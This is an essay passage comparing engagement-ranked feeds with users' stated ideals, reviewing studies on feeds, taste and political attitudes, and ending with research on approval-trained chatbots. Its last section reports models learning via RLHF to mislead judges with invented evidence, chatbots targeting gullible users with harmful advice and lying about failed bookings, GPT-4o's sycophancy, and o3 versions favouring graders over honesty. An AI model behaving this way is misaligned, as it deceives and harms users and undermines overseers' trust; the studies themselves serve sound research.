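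| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service that targeted their ideals. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. A company that judged the two by either clicks or enjoyment would choose the scandal.

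Readers liked the engagement-ranked content more, although critics sometimes suggest that people don't even like what engagement ranking gives them. But many of these readers thought they would have been better off with something else. This is a problem for defenders of engagement ranking, who often assume that a person who clicks on something and enjoys it has got what she wanted.

Neither model did very well. The alternative was a random article from the same ten, and 60% of those offered the ideal choice said they would prefer the random one. Some may just have been curious about what they would get. The experiment also involved only one article per person, so the finding about using the service again concerns people's intentions. They might find personal finance tips worthwhile at first but tire of them within days.

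The experiment offers some hope that behaviour can reveal ideals. Brown argued that even a well-meaning company would struggle to infer second-order desires from behavioural data. But the ideal model used only people's responses to other articles, and its recommendations still made them feel better off than the rival model's did. It could do this because the researchers had asked an earlier group about their ideals and trained the model to predict the answers. The responses also included saving an article for later, which probably takes more thought than stopping at a headline.

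### Do people mean what they tell a survey?

A defender of engagement ranking can object that these studies measure people's aspirations. People like to think that they read about serious subjects, such as pensions. If researchers ask someone what she would "ideally" read, and later whether reading it made her "better off", both answers may reflect how she likes to see herself.

A participant's willingness to pay and to use the service again is better evidence, because she wouldn't necessarily pay for an article that flatters her. But willingness to use the service again differed by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and nobody had to pay. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people approve of ideal-based recommendations, but weak evidence that they would keep using them.

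People might also give answers that make them look good, but the Twitter audit provides some evidence that this wasn't the main influence on their answers. Someone trying to impress a researcher would probably say she didn't want tweets insulting her political opponents, yet such tweets were about as common in the stated-preference timeline as in the engagement one. The coins in the study of young adults also made exaggeration harder, since a participant who gave five to a science magazine had only five left for everything else.

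A more serious objection is that the feed may have shaped people's answers. Milli and colleagues point out that people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time it influences even their chronological timeline. Years of engagement-ranked tweets might similarly have influenced what people say they want. But if the algorithm had taught people to want what it shows them, they should have liked the political tweets it chose. They liked those tweets less, which is harder to dismiss as an effect of the feed.

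Fatigue could have had the opposite effect. A user who has already read forty tweets about an election may be glad she read the last one and still not want another. The audit asked whether users wanted to see "tweets like it", so her answer would count as a rejection. Asking separately whether she was glad to have seen the tweet would help distinguish fatigue from dislike.

The feed influences clicks too, so these objections don't make clicks a better measure. A stronger test would give people each kind of feed for a month, in random order and without labels, then let them choose which to keep. Researchers could check a few months later whether people had switched back. Having used each feed, people would have less need to guess what their ideal selves might enjoy.

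### Letting users choose the values

Some researchers have tried asking people what they want from a whole feed, which avoids having to ask about every post. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed by values she selects from a list of 78, including "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Quality of Content". A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, as 0, 1 or 2. The user gives each value a positive or negative weight, and the post's total is

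$$
s_i = \sum_v r_{i,v}\,w_v,
$$

where $r_{i,v}$ is the model's score for value *v* in post *i*, and $w_v$ is the user's weight.

Suppose a user gives usefulness a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 0.5. If the model rates the explainer about rents 2 for usefulness and 0 for humour, the explainer gets 2 points. If it rates the car-park quarrel 0 for usefulness and 1 for humour, the quarrel gets half a point. A platform's own scoring formula works in much the same way, but here the user sets the weights and predicted clicks aren't included.

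In a test with 257 people, users re-ranked their feeds an average of 6.8 times in about ten minutes. They tended to give more weight to usefulness, cheerfulness and quality, and less to spam. In a separate set of 12 interviews, many people said the extension helped with their frustration at having so little control. One said that the "For You" page was often "a time drain", but kept going back to it.

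These users wanted more quality in their feeds, but the language model determined which posts had it. When Kolluri and colleagues compared the model with human raters on a sample of 12 values, its ratings matched theirs 81% of the time on whether a post expressed a value at all. That is good enough to change a feed noticeably, but people who want "Wisdom" may disagree about which posts are wise. A score from 0 to 2 is also the kind of simplified measure that worries Nguyen, although users can change its weight or drop it.

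Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether users can tell a feed ranked by their own values from one ranked by engagement. They had 141 people fill in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. The researchers then ranked tweets from each person's own feed by one of that person's most important values and showed the result beside the normal engagement ranking. People identified the feed ranked by their value in 76% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. They always recognised feeds ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance with a value about avoiding upsetting others.

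In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They were less able to recognise their feeds as they adjusted more values at once, though this decline levelled off. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the engagement rankings, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a measure that compares pairs of posts. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put the same post first in only about 53% of pairs.

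So engagement ranking gives people something very different from what they ask for when they can choose values. But people can recognise a feed without enjoying it, and someone who asks for tweets about caring may find twenty in a row tedious. Both tools also re-ranked posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so the feeds may have been more entertaining than feeds selected by values alone.

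### Why platforms still rely on behaviour

For years, platforms have asked users what they want. Benton (2021) reported in *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* that Facebook was expanding its use of direct feedback to learn which posts people found most valuable. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target.

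One reason is that engagement produces far more data than direct feedback. In 2022 Facebook introduced buttons for showing more or less of a kind of post. Meta (2022) explained that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, while the new buttons gave its engineers far fewer to train on. Suppose a user scrolls past 200 posts a day and presses "Show less" once a week. The system gets 1,400 records of how long she looked at a post for each direct statement of her preferences.

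Surveying people about every post would exhaust them, and an answer about one post may not apply to others. Companies can instead train a model to predict what people would say if asked, as YouTube did with its star ratings. This lets them use a few answers to rank posts for many users, but a person who never answers surveys still gets a feed based on her behaviour, interpreted using what similar people said.

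Researchers have proposed better ways to use the same records. One method, which Milli helped develop, uses passive signals such as viewing time only as far as they predict what people say they want. Another uses data on when users return, on the theory that a return visit reflects more lasting value than a click. That seems sensible when people return because they liked last night's videos, but they can also return out of habit, as Allcott and colleagues found with phone use.

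Companies also have a financial reason not to target users' ideals. Khambatta and colleagues expect them to resist doing so because they profit from engagement, and the fall from 52% to 40% in the experiment would worry any company that sells advertising. But how much engagement a platform loses depends on what it changes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an early study in which ranking anti-democratic posts lower had no measurable effect on engagement. Companies might therefore be able to remove some of what users dislike without losing much of their attention, even if a feed devoted to self-improvement would drive people away.

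### When words and behaviour conflict

Facebook now accepts typed requests for both its main feed and its short videos, and Hutchinson reports that recommendations should respond immediately. Spotify introduced a similar feature in the United States in September 2026, after a test in New Zealand. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) points out that listeners can now ask for a genre before they have played enough of it for the system to notice. This could have helped a disco fan in Knight's imagined 1978 who was curious about hip-hop.

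These requests don't always override behaviour. Meta's *User Control* says the company wants people "to be in charge" of the types of content they see, but Facebook combines their written requests with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Spotify's feature affects only the app's home page, and Spotify's help page *Taste Profile* says the feature can't apply rules such as "always show" or "never show". On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can make a public request to the algorithm, but PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that the request expires after three days.

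Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of a woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks she watches everything she can find about the illness. The results are reassuring and she loses interest, but her feed may keep showing her videos about it because of what she watched during those two weeks.

Suppose she now asks for fewer videos about illness. If the system treats her request as one more signal, its effect can wear off. In an invented scoring system, the topic starts with 5 points and loses 4 when she makes the request. If each illness video she then watches to the end adds half a point, eight videos will restore the original score. She may have watched them only because they were there, so her old habit would have cancelled her request even though she hadn't changed her mind. One of the people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed described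 something like this with "Not Interested" buttons, saying that the old topic came back after one "wrong turn".

Resetting the feed doesn't necessarily help, because the system starts learning from the user's behaviour again. On Instagram, for example, someone who stops to watch the same kinds of videos after a reset may soon have much the same feed as before.

A platform can instead let users say that some of their behaviour shouldn't count. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes how the company's engineers built such a feature. A parent who plays the same lullabies every night can exclude them, so that Spotify doesn't use them to infer her taste. The engineers built the exclusion into the core systems that supply her profile to the rest of the app, so it can affect search, radio and weekly playlists as well as the home page. This directly addresses the problem that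 a play may not reflect a user's taste, but she has to notice the mistake and correct it.

Trattner argues that when a user removes a topic or pauses it for a month, the platform should honour that choice until any pause ends or the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't cancel the request. If the user only asks to see less of a topic, the platform could still adapt to their behaviour, provided it makes the difference clear. He wants auditors to check weeks later whether excluded topics have returned. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

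A drawback of strict rules is that people forget what they asked for and their interests change. Someone who excluded cookery videos in January might take up baking in June and wonder why she never sees baking videos. If she starts searching for bread recipes, the platform could ask whether she wants to lift the exclusion. Facebook's follow-up questions about individual posts could serve the same purpose if the company also asked them when someone's behaviour contradicts an earlier request. The user could then decide whether she had changed her mind or merely slipped, which the platform can't reliably tell from her viewing.

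## Do feeds change tastes lastingly?

The ideal test of whether feeds change tastes would randomly assign people to different feeds, then measure their enjoyment and judgement off the platform long after their feeds had returned to normal. No published study of a commercial feed seems to have done all of this. The studies that come closest to measuring taste are small, and the large studies mostly record what people played. The biggest experiments that measured effects outside the feed were about politics.

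### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closest to the ideal design. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who listened to music for more than an hour a day but did not often listen to electronic music. Every weekday for four weeks, participants heard a three-minute mix of four tracks. Half heard only trance, a high-energy dance style, and the other half heard a different kind of electronic music each day. Four weeks after the sessions ended, participants repeated the questionnaire they had filled in at the start.

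Porcaro and colleagues asked people before and after a series of listening sessions whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each "yes" earned a point. Among the 94 people in the analysis, scores were significantly higher just after the sessions than before them. Four weeks later, scores no longer differed statistically significantly from where they started. The researchers conclude that openness fades quickly once people stop hearing the music.

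That conclusion may be too strong. Over the study, the share of people open to at least an hour a week rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. With so few participants, the researchers couldn't reliably tell a small lasting change from no change. The study also lacked a comparison group that heard no electronic music, so some people's answers may have changed just because they were asked repeatedly.

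The exposure also totalled only one hour, spread over twenty sessions of three minutes each. By comparison, participants whose Spotify listening the researchers could track played about 1,500 songs during the twelve weeks. A feed that shows someone true-crime videos every evening for a year has far more opportunity to influence them.

At the end of the study, participants thought they had come to like electronic music more, rating their earlier appreciation at 3.07 on a five-point scale and their current appreciation at 3.67. But in a reaction-time test of whether they linked the music with pleasant or unpleasant words, their associations had become slightly less positive. The two tests may measure different things, but people may also assume that spending weeks in a study about a genre has made them like it. Asking users whether a feed has changed their taste is therefore a poor substitute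 for measuring it before and after.

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, followed more than 300 Spotify users for six weeks as they explored a genre of their choice. They randomly gave some users a first playlist close to their existing tastes and others one more typical of the genre. The type of first playlist affected how personalised a playlist people asked for in the second session, but the effect then faded.

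Over the six weeks, participants' most-played songs on Spotify moved somewhat towards the genre they were exploring. But they had picked the genre themselves, and the researchers' tool saved its playlists to their Spotify accounts. Playing those playlists regularly would have changed a participant's most-played songs whether or not she enjoyed the music.

### When variety became free

*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) followed people for longer, through a much bigger change in what they could hear. It compared 448 people who took up Spotify with 448 similar people who didn't, over 62 weeks from May 2014. The data came from a service that recorded its members' listening across many platforms, including Spotify, iTunes and programs for playing music files on a computer.

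| Change after taking up Spotify | First two weeks | Up to week 24 | From week 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Songs played per week | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists per week | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different genres per week | +43% | +23% | +22% |
| Share of artists new to the listener (15% before) | +14 points | +4.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Share of new artists played more than once (60% before) | −9.3 points | −4.4 points | −4.0 points |

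People were less likely to return to a typical new artist, but six months on, a listener's favourite new song got more plays, relative to her overall favourite, than it would have before Spotify. Listeners were trying more music they didn't much care for and also finding a few songs they loved.

The increase in variety lasted, but so did the lower price of trying new music. An unfamiliar song cost money on iTunes but nothing extra on Spotify. Someone who had always been curious about Brazilian jazz could now listen to it without any change in taste. Datta and colleagues found that the effect on discovering new artists was about 40% larger than average among people who had previously concentrated on a few artists. They take this as a sign that cost, more than narrow taste, had held many of these listeners back.

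The study also provides little evidence about personalised recommendations, because Spotify launched Discover Weekly, its playlist of unfamiliar songs chosen for each user, less than two weeks before the data end. People also chose whether to join Spotify. The researchers matched those who joined with those who didn't on their earlier listening and found no difference in trends before adoption, but some people may have joined because they had just become keener on music. To test whether listening to more varied music had given people a lasting taste for variety, researchers could remove their access to Spotify and see whether they were now willing to pay for unfamiliar albums.

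### Do recommendations narrow what people hear?

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, had data on recommendations, and on over 100 million listeners. They represented each song as an arrow in a 40-dimensional space, arranged so that songs that often share a playlist point in similar directions. A listener's average arrow, $\vec\mu$, is the mean of the songs she plays, weighted by the number of plays. Her score is the average similarity between her songs and that mean:

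$$
\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\vec s_j\cdot\vec\mu}{\lVert\vec s_j\rVert\,\lVert\vec\mu\rVert},
$$

where $\vec s_j$ is the arrow for song *j* and $w_j$ is how often she played it. Someone who plays one song all month scores 1. If she divides her time equally between two songs whose arrows are the same length and at right angles, she scores about 0.71. If she plays one of them nine times as often as the other, she scores 0.91. A lower score therefore means more varied listening.

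The vast majority of listeners chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify chose for them through personalised playlists, radio and editors' playlists. People whose listening became more varied over a year tended to move away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim that recommendations caused the narrowing. A listener may put on an algorithmic playlist when she already wants more of the same, for instance while running, and search for music herself when she wants something different.

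They also found that people's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 from one month to the next and 0.56 after a year. This doesn't show that feeds leave people's tastes unchanged, because the score measures only how broad someone's listening is. A person who went from playing only metal to playing only jazz could have the same score throughout.

Evidence from Deezer, a French streaming service, gives less support to the idea that algorithms generally narrow listening. *Follow the guides* (2021), which analyses a year of listening by about 9,000 users, separates algorithmic recommendations from those of human editors. The two could have opposite effects on variety, and the direction of each effect depended on the type of user. According to CNRS News, people who often followed the algorithm heard more varied and less popular music than most FM music stations play, while those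 who relied on editors heard more from successful artists. Whether an algorithm seems to narrow people's listening therefore depends partly on whether it is compared with their own library or with the radio.

*Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a more recent analysis, reports that recommendations reduce the variety of genres people hear over time, especially for those who start with broad tastes. People who start with narrow tastes hear somewhat more variety, but mostly in genres close to what they already liked.

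Some of this pattern could be an artefact. If researchers pick out people whose listening is unusually broad one month, some of them will have had an unusual month, perhaps because they were choosing music for a wedding. Their later listening will look narrower even if no algorithm is involved. Given the one-year correlation of 0.56 on Spotify, people who start two standard deviations broader than the mean would, on average, be only about 1.1 standard deviations broader a year later. The same effect makes narrow listeners seem to broaden. It wouldn't explain an overall decline in variety, but ageing could. Neuroscience News reports an analysis of long-run listening data in which younger people listened broadly to contemporary pop and older people had more personal habits. Someone whose listening changes between 20 and 30 might have changed in much the same way without a recommendation algorithm.

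*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence on whether recommenders reinforce people's preferences as mixed and inconclusive. That seems fair, and more listening data alone won't settle the question, because none of these studies asked people to judge music that a platform hadn't shown them.

### A reminder to go to bed

A randomised experiment can rule out ageing and self-selection, but lasting behaviour can still be misleading evidence about tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms to get people to stop watching so late at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores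 between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus stopped for each user after they had received one reminder.

The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group eligible for reminders used the app 14.75% more at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more overall. The overall difference disappeared after about six weeks. Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

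The researchers think the recommender learned from the campaign, because it had previously shown some people few celebrity videos and had little chance to find out that they liked them. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

$$
\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommended videos played}.
$$

The average person in the comparison group received about eight celebrity videos a day and played about three. If the system sent her sixteen, she would play about six without liking celebrities any more than before. The system therefore causes any change in the number of videos sent, while a change in taste should alter the share played.

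After the campaign, the system recommended more videos from categories that celebrity fans tended to see, and fewer from unrelated ones such as books and farming. People also became more likely to play the videos it recommended, but this was true of nearly all categories and had no clear connection with celebrities. The researchers conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They can't fully rule out that people had become more attached to the app in general, though the time people spent on live streams, which the campaign didn't affect, stayed the same.

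Two results raise doubts about this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. If the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain the most. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 18% of the eligible group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, the people who saw one because of the campaign nearly doubled their night-time use that week.

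Perhaps some people got used to staying up late. The researchers' argument against habit concerns what people watched, but people can get used to being awake at three in the morning without getting used to watching any particular thing. They may watch more gaming videos at that hour.

A platform could separate these explanations by preventing its recommender from learning from the campaign week for half of the eligible users. If their night-time use also stayed high, the users themselves would have changed. That change could be in when they sleep, so researchers would need to ask them what they enjoyed to find out whether their taste had changed.

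### Political attitudes, measured away from the feed

Political attitudes aren't tastes, but researchers have measured them with surveys before and after changing people's feeds at random. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranking to a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part in the study, which they published in 2023 as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*

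People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Yet their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party didn't change significantly.

Studies of YouTube have also found little effect. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that stand in for a viewer who makes different choices. Some bots copied a real person's viewing history, while others copied it up to a point and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, especially when those people watched a lot of it. So YouTube's algorithm probably wasn't pulling most of these viewers towards extremes. But bots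 have no opinions to change, so researchers can use this method to study what a feed offers but not how it affects the person watching.

In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built an imitation of YouTube and tilted its recommendations towards one political side. This affected which videos people watched but had little effect on their views about policy, though the exposure was brief.

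The result from X looks different. In a 2023 experiment, published in 2026 as *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, including views on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

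This is compatible with the Facebook result, because Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off. Most people on Facebook in 2020 had already spent years with its ranking. If the ranking had changed their opinions, three months without it might not have changed them back, just as people who learned French by living in France would still speak it after three months away.

Gauthier and colleagues also found a more concrete reason for the difference. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed when the algorithm was off. The effects on X therefore lasted through users' own lists of accounts, whereas on the Chinese platform the recommender may have preserved the effects of one week's viewing.

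The platforms differed as well. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the timelines that Milli and colleagues had collected from Twitter users in February 2023. The algorithm made right-leaning accounts more visible to both Democrats and Republicans than chronological order did. An algorithm with a consistent slant is more likely to move average opinion than one that shows each side more of what it already likes. Meta had also temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the people who kept the algorithm may have had an unusually mild version of it.

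The experiment on X also has limits. The people who switched to the algorithm had earlier chosen the chronological feed, so a new feed may have swayed them more or less easily than it would most users. The researchers also surveyed opinions at the end of the seven weeks, not months later. Like the Facebook researchers, they found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. Some of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from comparing different outcomes.

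These results are only a rough guide to taste. Americans heard about the 2020 election from television, relatives and lawn signs, so changing one source may have mattered little. Someone may come across a style of short comedy only in her feed, which could give the feed more influence over whether she learns to like it. Still, the experiments suggest that researchers who want to know whether a feed creates tastes should study people who are new to it. They should also track which artists these people follow and which playlists they save, because someone may keep hearing an artist due to an earlier follow rather than a lasting preference.

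### Changes that reach everyone

An experiment on individuals compares two groups, so it misses any effect that both groups share. Suppose years of short videos have made everyone less patient with slow films, partly because people watch the videos and partly because directors have started cutting films faster. A participant who gives up short videos for three months will still see the faster films. If her own viewing of short videos accounts for 1 point of a 6-point drop in patience, even a perfect experiment will detect only that 1 point.

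Feeds give creators reasons to change what they make. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 left-leaning Twitter users with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of them saw each account. In the chronological timelines, six of the ten most widely seen accounts belonged to news organisations such as the *New York Times* and the Associated Press. None of the six made the top ten in the algorithmic timelines, where several political commentators took their place. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, reached 94 of these users through the chronological timelines and 179 through the algorithmic ones.

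Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating material or if Musk replied to them or shared their posts. After the researchers controlled for these factors and for verification by Twitter, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. The analysis is correlational, but an ambitious commentator could easily take it as a reason to post more agitating material, especially since the platform later began paying people for popular posts. If enough commentators wrote more angrily as a result, people with chronological feeds would see angrier posts too.

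*Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) uses networks to measure the complexity of musical compositions. It finds that newer genres are simpler and more alike, and that even classical music and jazz have become less complex over time. The researchers suggest this is partly because far more people can now compose and partly because musicians and listeners share music in highly connected environments.

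Feeds may have contributed to music becoming simpler, but the study doesn't separate their influence from that of cheap recording software or amateurs without formal training. Simpler music isn't necessarily worse, either, since a punk song may need only three chords.

Other listeners also affect what a person comes to like. The Music Lab experiments showed how much people's choices depend on what earlier listeners chose, and a teenager who never opens TikTok will still hear its hit songs at parties. To measure this influence, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole school or town and compare it with others.

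Governments sometimes do something similar by accident. India banned TikTok in June 2020, and tens of millions of people lost the app at once. But Instagram launched its own short-video feed there within days, so the ban didn't rid the country of feeds of that kind.

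## Do chatbots trained on approval distort judgements of quality?

Chatbots are trained partly on people's opinions of their answers, while feeds rely mostly on users' behaviour. Critics of engagement ranking often want platforms to ask users what they think, but people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or that merely flatter them. Training chatbots on that approval may produce more such answers.

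### From a rating to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give more useful answers. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a typical version, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. If it gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

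$$
\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},
$$

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. The chatbot then writes a large number of new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers use a reward model because it would cost too much to have people rate every answer.

The reward model learns what raters approve of, including their mistakes. Suppose that raters accept every correct answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If a fraction *c* of the chatbot's answers are correct, its approval rate is

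$$
\text{approval} = c + (1-c)f.
$$

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and raters approve all the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 70% of answers overall. If the share of correct answers rises to 60%, approval rises to 76%. But if the share stays at half and the wrong answers become more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, approval rises to 82.5%. Training that rewards approval alone would therefore favour making wrong answers more convincing over making more answers correct.

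### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage several thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

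The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers about passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could consult the passage or run the program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

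For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
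| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, the share of the judges' verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of made-up statistics in the model's argument.

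The programs became harder to read, with fewer clearly labelled parts, so judges relied on running a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose because people checking programs tended to write similar ones. Approval training can therefore favour faults that raters' checks miss, even when this makes answers harder to read.

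The judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the judges weren't simply trying less hard. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The models were tiny by today's standards, and judges with a few hours for each question would have caught more mistakes. But people often ask a chatbot for help because they don't have that much time. The experiment is good evidence that approval training can make people worse at judging whether an answer is correct, but weaker evidence about judgements of quality where no answer key exists.

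### When the raters are the users

A company can also train a chatbot on feedback from its own users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This feedback is free and plentiful. However, a user's conversation may reveal what she is like and what she hopes to hear, which is information the chatbot usually lacks about a hired rater.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage these users to do harmful things while giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of the 2% included signs that they were gullible or overdependent, but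 the chatbot could also learn to target them from other clues.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average results. Among 1,000 typical users, only about 20 would be susceptible, so even if the chatbot gave all of them terrible advice, 98% of the conversations would look fine. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

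Filtering out bad conversations before training helped in some settings and backfired in others. One chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had actually failed. After the researchers used another model to remove harmful examples from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

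Language models played all the users in the experiment, so it can't show how many real people are susceptible. The simulations in which recommenders changed their users' preferences have the same limitation.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

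OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, which may cover whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had already said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

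Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, but they had no figures to cite, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported them. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The episode resembles what Nguyen fears from scores, because OpenAI chose a clear measure over a vaguer but better judgement.

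It also complicates the case for asking users what they want. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but people usually give it within seconds of reading an answer, before acting on the advice. The readers who received articles matched to their ideals had at least finished reading before they said whether they felt better off. For advice about whether to leave a job, a rating six months later would be far more informative, but few people would remember to give one.

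OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be, because the company changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. But the account shows that a model can please the people who try it even though its developers conclude within days that it is worse.

### Does training favour the grader over the user?

Newer models also learn from automatic graders, such as programs that check whether code works. Flattery doesn't sway these graders, but a model could still learn to aim for whatever they reward instead of what the user needs. This is hard to detect from ordinary answers, because the two aims usually lead to the same behaviour.

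In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished pleasing graders from pleasing users by changing what models believed each group preferred. They wrote thousands of fake documents, including news articles and company style guides, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. For example, one copy learned that graders preferred one way of writing a list in code and that users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the first style in 80% of programs and the second copy used it in 30%, the 50-point gap would show that the model was following graders' preferences over users'.

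The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, both when it was in conflict with users and when it was in conflict with OpenAI's leaders. When the documents instead put users in conflict with the leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training.

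In another test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
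| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

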